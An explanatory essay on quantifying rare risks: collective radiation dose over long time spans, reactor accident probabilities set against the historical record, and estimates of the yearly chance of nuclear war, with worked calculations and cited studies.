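Uranium mills leave piles of crushed rock called tailings. The rock contains thorium-230, which decays into radium and then into radon, a radioactive gas, and can keep producing radon for several hundred thousand years. In the 1970s the physicist Robert Pohl drew attention to the deaths analysts would predict if they added up the radon doses for as long as the thorium lasted. Another physicist, Bernard Cohen, replied that extending the period even further would reverse the result and show mining saving lives, since erosion would eventually have brought the uranium to the surface anyway.

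Beninson and Beninson (1985), in *Radiological Impact of Radioactive Waste Management*, calculated the dose for each gigawatt-year of electricity, roughly what a large reactor produces in a year. They assumed two metres of soil over the tailings and sparse populations nearby. For an ordinary reactor whose spent fuel goes to disposal, the radon dose totals 1,100 person-sieverts if the pile stays undisturbed for a time comparable with the average life of the thorium in it. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is 55 deaths, or about one every 2,000 years. Counting only the first 500 years gives about a quarter of one death.

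They considered 1,100 person-sieverts an overestimate, since wind and water would probably erode the pile or dust would bury it. If the material stays in place for only about 1,000 years, the radon dose falls to 9.6 person-sieverts, or half a death. But the eroded material washes into rivers and the sea, and people then take in radium through water and food. With an upper estimate for that route, the total is 370 person-sieverts, or about 18 deaths. Erosion therefore reduces the predicted deaths by about two-thirds, compared with 99% if only radon is counted.

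Reactors and reprocessing plants also release carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. It becomes part of carbon dioxide, spreads through the atmosphere and enters everyone's food, so, as in the worked example, the whole world population receives a minute dose for a very long time. Only about 6% of the carbon-14 decays in the first 500 years. People receive a larger share of the total dose in that time, because the oceans gradually take up much of the carbon, which reduces later doses, but a 500-year limit still leaves out thousands of years of exposure.

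Projections of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident differ more than tenfold, mainly because analysts counted different populations. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization later projected about 5,000 more among nearly 7 million people in less contaminated areas of the three countries. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues included the rest of Europe and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065. The British radiation scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner counted the whole world and projected 30,000 to 60,000.

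These totals are less contradictory than they look, because wider counts add many people with little risk each. The average risk is about 1 in 150 in the Forum's group, 1 in 1,400 in the group that the WHO added, and far smaller for most other Europeans. The linear model is hardest to check for the people added by wider counts. The UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to project deaths among people with low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. When the count stops matters less for Chernobyl than for carbon-14, since caesium-137, the main long-term source of exposure, has a half-life of only 30 years.

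### Where to stop counting

Analysts have sometimes used a 500-year limit to estimate yearly doses rather than to count deaths. Beninson and Beninson describe it as a way to find the highest average dose that people will receive in any one year if nuclear power continues for 500 years. In the final year, a person is exposed to what remains of the releases from every earlier year. Their combined dose equals the dose that a single year's release delivers over its first 500 years, so the calculation doesn't need to include later doses.

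In the worked example, suppose each year of operation gives everyone 0.001 microsieverts a year for the next 10,000 years. After 500 years of operation, the combined releases give everyone 0.5 microsieverts a year, which is 1/600 of the ICRP's limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year for a waste repository. The 500-year sum is the right one for checking the annual dose against this limit, but it gives no reason to think that the 4,750 deaths predicted for later years will not happen.

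A cut-off is also a crude way to give less weight to the future. With a cut-off at 500 years, a death in year 499 counts fully, while one in year 501 isn't counted. Discounting reduces the weight gradually, though it can reduce the total even more. At 1% a year, the example's 5,000 deaths are equivalent to about 50 present deaths, and deaths after year 500 contribute less than one of those 50.

ICRP's *Radiological Protection Policy for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (Publication 77, 1997) recommends separating collective doses into blocks by size of dose and by time where necessary, so that decision-makers can see the parts of the total. Everyone in the example receives the same dose, so only the division by time matters.

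| Years from now | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 to 500 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 500 to 10,000 | 95,000 | 4,750 |

In the table, 95% of the predicted deaths come from the period analysts know least about. Roger Clarke, then the ICRP's chairman, pointed out in the IAEA Bulletin (2000) that the number of people exposed, their doses and the link between dose and illness all become more uncertain with time. Publication 77 calls for critical examination of collective doses beyond several thousand years and of health effects beyond several hundred.

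Publication 103, the ICRP's 2007 general recommendations, advised against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The commission's later guidance, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), repeats this advice and warns that such results would be "more misleading than informative". It still recommends using collective dose to choose between protective measures, for example when deciding whether to expose a few workers to larger doses or many to smaller ones.

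That distinction is hard to maintain when one measure costs more than another. Someone must then decide how much avoiding a person-sievert is worth, and the answer usually depends on how many deaths that dose is assumed to cause. The NRC's example of $5,200 per person-rem is such a price.

### Small risks to many people

Publication 77 also warned against ignoring a collective dose because the individual doses are small. If the linear model is right, a rule that ignored trivial doses would reward dilution. A plant that exposed 1,000 neighbours to 1 millisievert each could build a taller chimney and spread the same collective dose over a billion people, making each dose trivial without changing the predicted number of deaths. Many plants could do the same, and each operator could truthfully say that its own releases added almost nothing to anyone's risk.

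Uncertainty about the model does not make the expected harm zero either. Someone who gives the linear model a 50% chance of being right, and expects no deaths if it is wrong, should expect 2,500 deaths in the worked example. This is a good reason to keep the small doses in the calculation, but a weaker reason to spend $26 billion on preventing them, because the 2,500 figure depends on a probability that nobody can derive from data and on the assumption that population and medicine will not change for 10,000 years.

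Spending to reduce tiny doses can also lead to deaths elsewhere. Clarke wrote that misunderstandings of collective dose calculated without limits in space or time had led to "the misapplication of resources". The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that strict rules for low doses have probably increased the total harm to health from America's energy system by holding back nuclear power. That depends on how much nuclear power the rules prevented and what was used instead. Still, anyone who counts small radiation risks should also count the small risks from the alternatives, including air pollution that reaches millions of people.

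### The American order of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear model and on the ALARA rule, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they already meet the legal limits. He told the commission to consider fixed limits instead. In 2021 the NRC had rejected three petitions against the linear model, finding no compelling evidence that small doses are beneficial.

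In March 2026, E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* reported, citing anonymous sources, that a draft would remove both the linear model and ALARA from the regulations. The proposal the NRC released in July kept the model. The commission found no alternative with enough scientific support and no agreed threshold below which radiation carries no cancer risk. It proposed dropping ALARA, which the Energy Department had abandoned in January, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under a new "graded approach", operators would have to take more precautions as doses rose past set levels towards the limits.

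The NRC can without contradiction accept that small doses carry some risk and stop requiring operators to keep reducing them, because its objection to ALARA is that it has no clear stopping point. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh comparing ALARA to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with an added duty to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objected that the change would remove companies' incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public.

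A fairly small increase in collective dose could decide the dispute. The NRC's draft analysis estimates that the proposal would save the industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year, although it leaves some costs and benefits unquantified. At $5,200 per person-rem, those savings would justify an increase of about 2,000 person-rem, or roughly one predicted death, a year. If doses rose by more than that, the proposal would fail by the standard of its own example.

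Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in early December. The nuclear industry wants broader changes. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reported in November that the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, objects to a "double standard" in which regulators control planned man-made exposures, however small, but not doses from food, the environment or flights. The comparison helps show how small a dose is, but airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey, while people exposed to carbon-14 in 5,000 years will have had no say in its release.

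## Reactor accident probabilities and the accidents that followed

Reactor accidents are among the few rare disasters whose calculated probability people can compare with what happened. Engineers have calculated the probability of a reactor core melting since the 1970s, and by 2012 the world's power reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). People can count the cores that have melted, even though nobody can tell which cancer deaths were caused by tiny radiation doses.

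The earliest estimates were close to guesses. In 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low it was.

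### Event trees and fault trees

In probabilistic risk assessment, which replaced the poll, analysts map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, then combine the probabilities of the individual failures to calculate how likely an accident is. The first full-scale use was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They analysed two new plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980.

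A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if it loses its cooling water. An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. For Surry, one tree started with a leak through a hole between half an inch and two inches across, which Rasmussen's team expected about once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps should then inject water. The team's results imply that they would fail about 9 times in 1,000, so the yearly probability of a core melt by this route is

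0.001 × 0.009 = 0.000009, or 9 in a million.

If the injection works, the emergency system must later switch to recirculating the water. A failure at that stage added another 6 in a million. After including rarer sequences and the uncertainty of the inputs, the team estimated a total of about 20 in a million for leaks of this size.

Analysts get a figure such as the 9 in 1,000 from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. In the team's example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails. If each failure has a probability of 0.001, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities instead of adding them. The analyst continues down the tree to parts such as valves,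 which fail often enough for there to be statistics.

Even those statistics were rough, because reactors had not run long enough to show how often most parts fail. The team used records from fossil-fuel plants and chemical works instead. For most parts, the highest plausible failure rate was 10 to 100 times the lowest.

### The 1975 result and its critics

The team calculated a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt. They expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactive material.

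The study's executive summary compared these results with everyday risks.

| Cause of death | A person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The reactor figure covers only deaths soon after an accident. The team also estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year could cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. The summary gave that number on a later page but left it out of the comparison, on the ground that nobody had similar figures for other kinds of accident.

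After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of failures with a shared cause was inadequate. Other errors were on the cautious side. For example, the team had given no credit to operators who improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. The reviewers called the report inscrutable and said its executive summary described the contents poorly, but they considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

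One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the upper limit supported by operating experience. Large commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The calculated rate was 200 times lower than that limit, and the difference depended entirely on the trees and the numbers in them.

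Others thought the study too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could be too low by a factor of less than 4. Although the company had helped to analyse the data for the original study, it thought the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

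### Small leaks and operators at Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, much as a small leak would. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

Rasmussen's team had identified both weaknesses. At Surry, which had the same general type of reactor, small leaks contributed more to the core-melt probability than any other kind of accident, including large pipe breaks. For large breaks, the team found that the chance of failure during recirculation depended mostly on whether operators set up the system correctly. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were paying enough attention to small leaks and human error.

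This is the best evidence that the method can rank dangers usefully, but the team had not foreseen the accident itself. In each branch of the study's event trees, a system either worked or failed, and the core either melted completely or not at all. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps worked until operators turned them down, and about half the core melted. The team was also right that a core melt would not necessarily do great harm to the public, since little radioactive iodine escaped.

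### Counting the accidents

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared calculated frequencies of core damage with the worldwide record, which it put at three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The count is three if Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) are each treated as one event, and five if the three reactors that melted at Fukushima are counted separately.

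| Basis | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 calculation | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Fukushima counted once | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Fukushima counted three times, fewer reactor-years | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The observed rate is 4 to 10 times the calculated one. With so few accidents, chance could account for some of the difference. At the calculated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.75 core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more is about 4%. Given three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The record is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the 1975 figure was too low for the world's reactors. It is much stronger evidence against a rate 12 times lower than that figure,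 at which the probability of three or more core melts would be about 1 in 26,000.

These calculations count Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the meltdowns are not independent evidence. An estimate of how many reactors will melt down should still count all three.

People also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. Chernobyl's design was very different from those of the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied. The team also warned against applying its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because it expected newer plants to be safer. On a strict view, only American reactors are a fair test. A hundred of them running for 40 years would accumulate 4,000 reactor-years, in which the study's rate predicts 0.2 core melts. One happened, and the probability of at least one was 18%, so the strict test provides very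 little evidence about the study's accuracy. Including other countries' reactors adds more accidents, but those reactors are less like the ones in the study.

The calculations were less accurate for large releases of radioactive material. The highest commonly calculated rate was 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. According to the 2012 paper, that rate implies about 0.1 large releases in the history of nuclear power, but two to four occurred. If Chernobyl is excluded and Fukushima is counted as a single release, the total is still one.

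Statisticians can also estimate accident rates directly from the record, without event trees. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses 174 accidents since 1946 and measures their size in dollars. It estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. With about 400 reactors in the world, the first estimate corresponds to roughly one accident per 5,800 reactor-years. That is close to the rate found by counting core melts, although an expensive accident need not involve a core melt.

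This approach includes causes that nobody put in a fault tree. But the rate of accidents fell significantly after Chernobyl, so the estimate depends on how much weight the older years get. The largest losses are also hard to estimate because Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. One more accident of that size would change the estimate considerably.

Since the 2012 count, the world's reactors have added about 400 reactor-years annually, bringing the total to about 20,000. At the 1975 rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, one core melt would be expected in that time. With no further core melts since 2012, there have been three, and the probability of at least three at that rate rises to 8%. Checking a rate that low takes generations, even with hundreds of reactors. At a rate of one in a million, the same fleet would have a core melt about once in 2,500 years.

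### Common causes and missing scenarios

Multiplying probabilities is correct only when the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10 chance of losing the grid in a given year, and its diesel generators fail 1 time in 100 when needed. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all power is 1 in 1,000. A flood that disables both the grid connection and the generators, with a yearly chance of 1 in 500, raises the total to about 3 in 1,000. A second, equally reliable set of generators in the same basement would almost eliminate the risk from independent failures, but the flood risk of 2 in 1,000 would remain.

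Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators. Rasmussen's team searched for such connections and found, for example, that debris from a coolant pump's flywheel could disable the emergency injection after a large pipe break. The team knew that earlier analyses of complex machines had produced implausibly small failure probabilities, and it regarded common causes as the most uncertain part of its work.

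Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculation cannot account for dependencies between a reactor's protections and the events that test them, and so tends to underestimate the risk. A tsunami, for instance, can both create the need for emergency power and destroy its source. Analysts can include the dependencies they know about, as Rasmussen's team did when it gave the same safety system different failure probabilities in different accidents. The argument is strongest for dependencies nobody has noticed, which usually make the true risk higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

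Leaving a scenario out is a different error from giving it too low a probability. Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the likelihood. It did consider floods and tidal waves, but expected them to add little to the risk at American plants. If that judgement was wrong, listing more scenarios would not have corrected it. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as Rasmussen's team claimed. They asked analysts for reasonable assurance that any omitted scenarios add little to the risk, rather than a complete list.

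### When the analysis itself is wrong

A calculation can also fail because of a mistaken theory or simple arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of an accident only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X means that the accident happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that".

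Suppose an analyst calculates a core-melt rate of 5 in 100,000 a year. There is a 5% chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.00005 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000975,

or about 10 in 100,000. The possible flaw doubles the risk. If engineers then improved the design until the calculated rate was one in a million, the total would fall only to about 5 in 100,000, since nearly all of it would come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Beyond some point, checking the analysis reduces the estimated risk more than further improvements to the calculated figure.

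Serious flaws are common enough to matter at these probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such errors even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted the contribution of one form of lithium.

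It is harder to estimate how likely the accident is if the analysis is flawed. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists calculated a chance of less than 2 in a billion a year that it would produce a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. They repaired it and arrived at an even lower limit, less than one in a trillion, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

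One objection to the formula is that a flaw could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for reactors, because the true risk could be somewhat lower than 5 in 100,000, but it could be higher by a much larger amount. If half the possible flaws in the example meant a rate of zero and half meant 1 in 1,000, the result would still rise to about 7 in 100,000.

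The reactor accident record also makes an average accident rate much above 1 in 1,700 implausible, even if every analysis is wrong, although individual plants may be worse. There is no such record for a collider that might destroy the Earth or a waste repository that must last a million years. In such cases, Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that if one fails another may still hold.

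### How regulators use the numbers

Much of the method's value comes from finding weaknesses that engineers can fix without knowing the overall risk. At Surry, two valves in a row kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of an emergency cooling system designed for 600. If both failed, the pressure would almost certainly burst the emergency system. The reactor would then lose its coolant through a break outside the containment building, and lose part of its emergency cooling at the same time. Lewis and colleagues reported that the affected reactors had a remedy by 1978.

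The study also helped rank dangers. Rasmussen's team estimated that the steel vessel around the core would rupture once in 10 million reactor-years, and calculated that the true rate would have to be at least 100 times higher to matter to the total risk. Spending on small leaks would therefore do more good than spending on stronger vessels, even if the vessel estimate was wrong by a factor of ten. A ranking is less trustworthy when analysts have badly underestimated a whole class of accidents, such as floods, because the operator may then buy pumps when the plant needs a higher sea wall.

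The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended its analysis to five plants in the late 1980s, in a study called NUREG-1150, and appointed a special committee to review it. The NRC now describes its approach as "risk-informed", meaning that it considers calculated probabilities alongside engineering judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts can use a plant's risk study to judge the importance of a fault, such as a broken emergency pump. If small leaks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, and the fault raised the chance that emergency injection would fail from 0.9% to 5% for a tenth of a year, it would add about 4 in a million to the probability of a core melt.

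That result depends on the absolute size of the numbers as well as their order. According to Wortman and colleagues, American regulators require a calculated core-damage frequency before they license a reactor, and the reported value can trigger inspections. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can leave a plant without an inspection it needs, while an inspection triggered by a high estimate only takes some time and money.

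## Estimating the yearly chance of nuclear war

Nobody has attacked with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so researchers can't estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war by counting cases, as they can for reactor meltdowns. They rely instead on other evidence, such as the length of the peace, past crises, false alarms in early warning systems, or the judgement of specialists. The main estimates run from about 0.02% to 2% a year, which implies a 2% to 87% chance of war within a century.

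### From 81 years without an attack

The simplest estimate uses only the length of the peace. Laplace's rule, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, applies to an event that has happened s times in n trials. It puts the probability of the event at the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no attacks in 81 years, the result is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the analyst first assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which implies an average risk of 50% a year before the analyst considers any evidence. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100% and leads to an estimate of about 0.6% a year. An analyst who keeps Laplace's assumption but counts 1945 as a year with an attack gets 2/84, or 2.4%.

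The 81 years without a nuclear attack help us rule out high yearly risks more than they help us choose between low ones. If the yearly risk were 3.6%, the chance of going that long without an attack would be 5%. By the usual statistical convention, any lower risk, such as 1%, 0.1% or 0.001%, is therefore compatible with what happened.

Compounding this average rate would give a 70% chance of an attack within a century, which overstates the long-term risk. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of no attack in the next 100 years is 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of an attack is 55%.

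### From near misses

In a count of attacks, 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, is no different from any other peaceful year. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, tried to use the crisis as evidence in a 2008 article. He explained the calculation to his students step by step in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. Between 1960 and 2010 he found three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the US missile defence system in eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is 6% a year, and one of the three led to a crisis. Hellman then put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this use leads to full-scale war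 at 10% to 50% as well. The yearly risk of full-scale war is therefore between

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, and

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The number of starting events does not affect Hellman's estimate. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, and thirty events with one crisis would give the same rate. The estimate depends on that single crisis and two judgements about escalation, and those judgements account for the whole 25-fold range.

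The people who managed the crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. President Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes and gave little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too confident, but it doesn't establish 10% as the minimum. Using Bundy's 1% lowers the bottom of the estimated range to 0.002% a year.

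Hellman called his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. But it is a lower bound only if his two escalation probabilities are not too high.

Andrew Bennett, who has examined the use of case studies in this field, notes that public lists of near misses are biased and incomplete because governments keep some of the records secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies cannot produce precise estimates. It is unclear how much a near miss should raise an estimate, since it is evidence both that leaders got into danger and that they got out of it.

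### From false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees, a method from reactor analysis, to study one way a nuclear war could start. In this scenario, a false alarm convinces American or Russian leaders that they are under attack, and they launch missiles in what they believe is retaliation.

The American warning system has three levels of response. A signal from one sensor leads to a first conference, where operators look for an innocent explanation. There were between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm the signal, officers hold a threat assessment. There were either two of these a year or none. At the third level, the president decides whether to launch. No American alarm is known to have reached this level. The nearest Russian equivalent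 came in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from a submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to launch.

Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range and ran the model 10,000 times. The mean was 2% a year, the median was 0.9%, and 90% of results lay between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

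The model includes a lot of detail about sensors and missile flight times, but it also needs the probability that a serious alarm reaches a leader and the probability that the leader then launches. Barrett and colleagues estimated both with the starting assumption behind Laplace's rule. A simplified calculation for one country in calm times shows how much this matters. Serious alarms averaged 0.86 a year, which makes about 32 over the 37 years the model covers. If none reached a leader, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 34 chance that the next one will. If a leader has faced such an alarm once and did not launch, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch next time. The yearly risk is then

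0.86 × 1/34 × 1/3 = 0.0084, or about 0.8%.

With the Jeffreys prior, the same history gives 0.3%.

Oddly, the simplified calculation would still give about 0.8% if there had been half as many serious alarms, because weaker evidence that alarms are harmless would offset the lower number of alarms. Barrett and colleagues found a milder effect in their model, where reducing the number of alarms lowered the risk, but less than proportionally.

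The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both kept their forces at a lower state of alert half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5%. Moving the submarines also reduces the risk more than lowering alert levels when only one country acts, and when leaders ignore alarms outside a crisis. But the model assumes that neither precaution creates new dangers. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country could exploit its rival's belief that the submarines are far away to launch a surprise attack at short range.

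### From expert judgement

Other researchers have asked people to estimate the probability directly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 nuclear policy specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

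The median answer was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among members of the American public. A quarter of the specialists answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 18.5% or more.

The result therefore depends mostly on whose judgement one trusts. The superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions settled within one to six months. The specialists know more about nuclear weapons, but nobody has been able to score their forecasts of nuclear war. Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict what the median specialist would say, since earlier research suggests that such forecasts can be as accurate as those rewarded for being right. These predictions can be checked before 2045, but the check cannot reveal an error that all the specialists share.

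The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how closely skilled forecasters and specialists agree on the chance of nuclear use and of later escalation. It treats the size of their disagreement as some indication of how uncertain the forecasts are.

The table converts the 2024 survey's answers into yearly rates over about 20 years.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
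|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear attack | 1.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 2% (mean), 0.9% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Some of the estimates differ because they are for different events, but others contradict each other. A launch after a false alarm is one kind of nuclear attack, so it cannot be more likely than an attack of any kind. Yet the mean estimate for such a launch is higher than the estimate for any attack from Laplace's rule.

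Agreement between the methods can also be misleading when they share inputs. Barrett and colleagues point out that their median is close to Hellman's later estimate of about 1% a year from all causes. But they took their most likely rate for a US-Russian crisis, 2% a year, from Hellman, who got it by counting one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in 50 years.

### Why survival is weak evidence

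Nobody would be left to study the historical record after a war that killed everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth where the risk of such a war is 2% a year, and another 1,000 where it is 0.1%. After 81 years, people survive on about 195 of the dangerous planets and 922 of the safer ones. Survivors on both kinds of planet find no such war in their historical record.

People disagree about what they should conclude. On one view, their survival is not evidence about the risk, because they could not have observed anything else. On another, it is evidence of safety, because a larger share of the safer planets have survivors. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would stay 50% confident in the lower rate on the first view, but become 83% confident in it on the second.

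This is a much smaller problem for wars that most people would survive. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is real evidence. The bias grows with the share of humanity killed, which makes the record least informative about the worst wars. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes an analysis of deaths in past wars, treats this bias as negligible before 1960 because a conflict affecting all of mankind was so unlikely, but says that risk has been much higher since then, especially because of nuclear weapons.

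The yearly risk also changes with politics. Suppose it is 0.1% in a calm year and 10% in a crisis year, and one year in 50 is a crisis year. The average is about 0.3%, which is three times too high for a calm year and more than thirty times too low for a crisis year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the situation to a game of Russian roulette in which the players had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years and were now pulling it every year.

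Forecasters disagreed in late 2022 about how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI that also considered how war might delay the technology, collected their estimates. In October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate one there within 12 months, and in November the company Good Judgment gave 5%. Russia did not detonate one, which was the more likely outcome under both estimates.

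Even the long peace between the great powers could be luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as if their underlying rate never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The model gives a 43% chance that any 100-year period will include a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The peace has therefore been too short to show that nuclear deterrence works, though deterrence may still have prevented wars.

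### Decisions with and without the estimates

Hellman began his analysis because officials were rejecting changes to nuclear policy as too risky, although he could find no study estimating the risk of the existing policy. Officials could compare two policies without such an estimate, but they needed one to judge whether the existing risk was tolerable.

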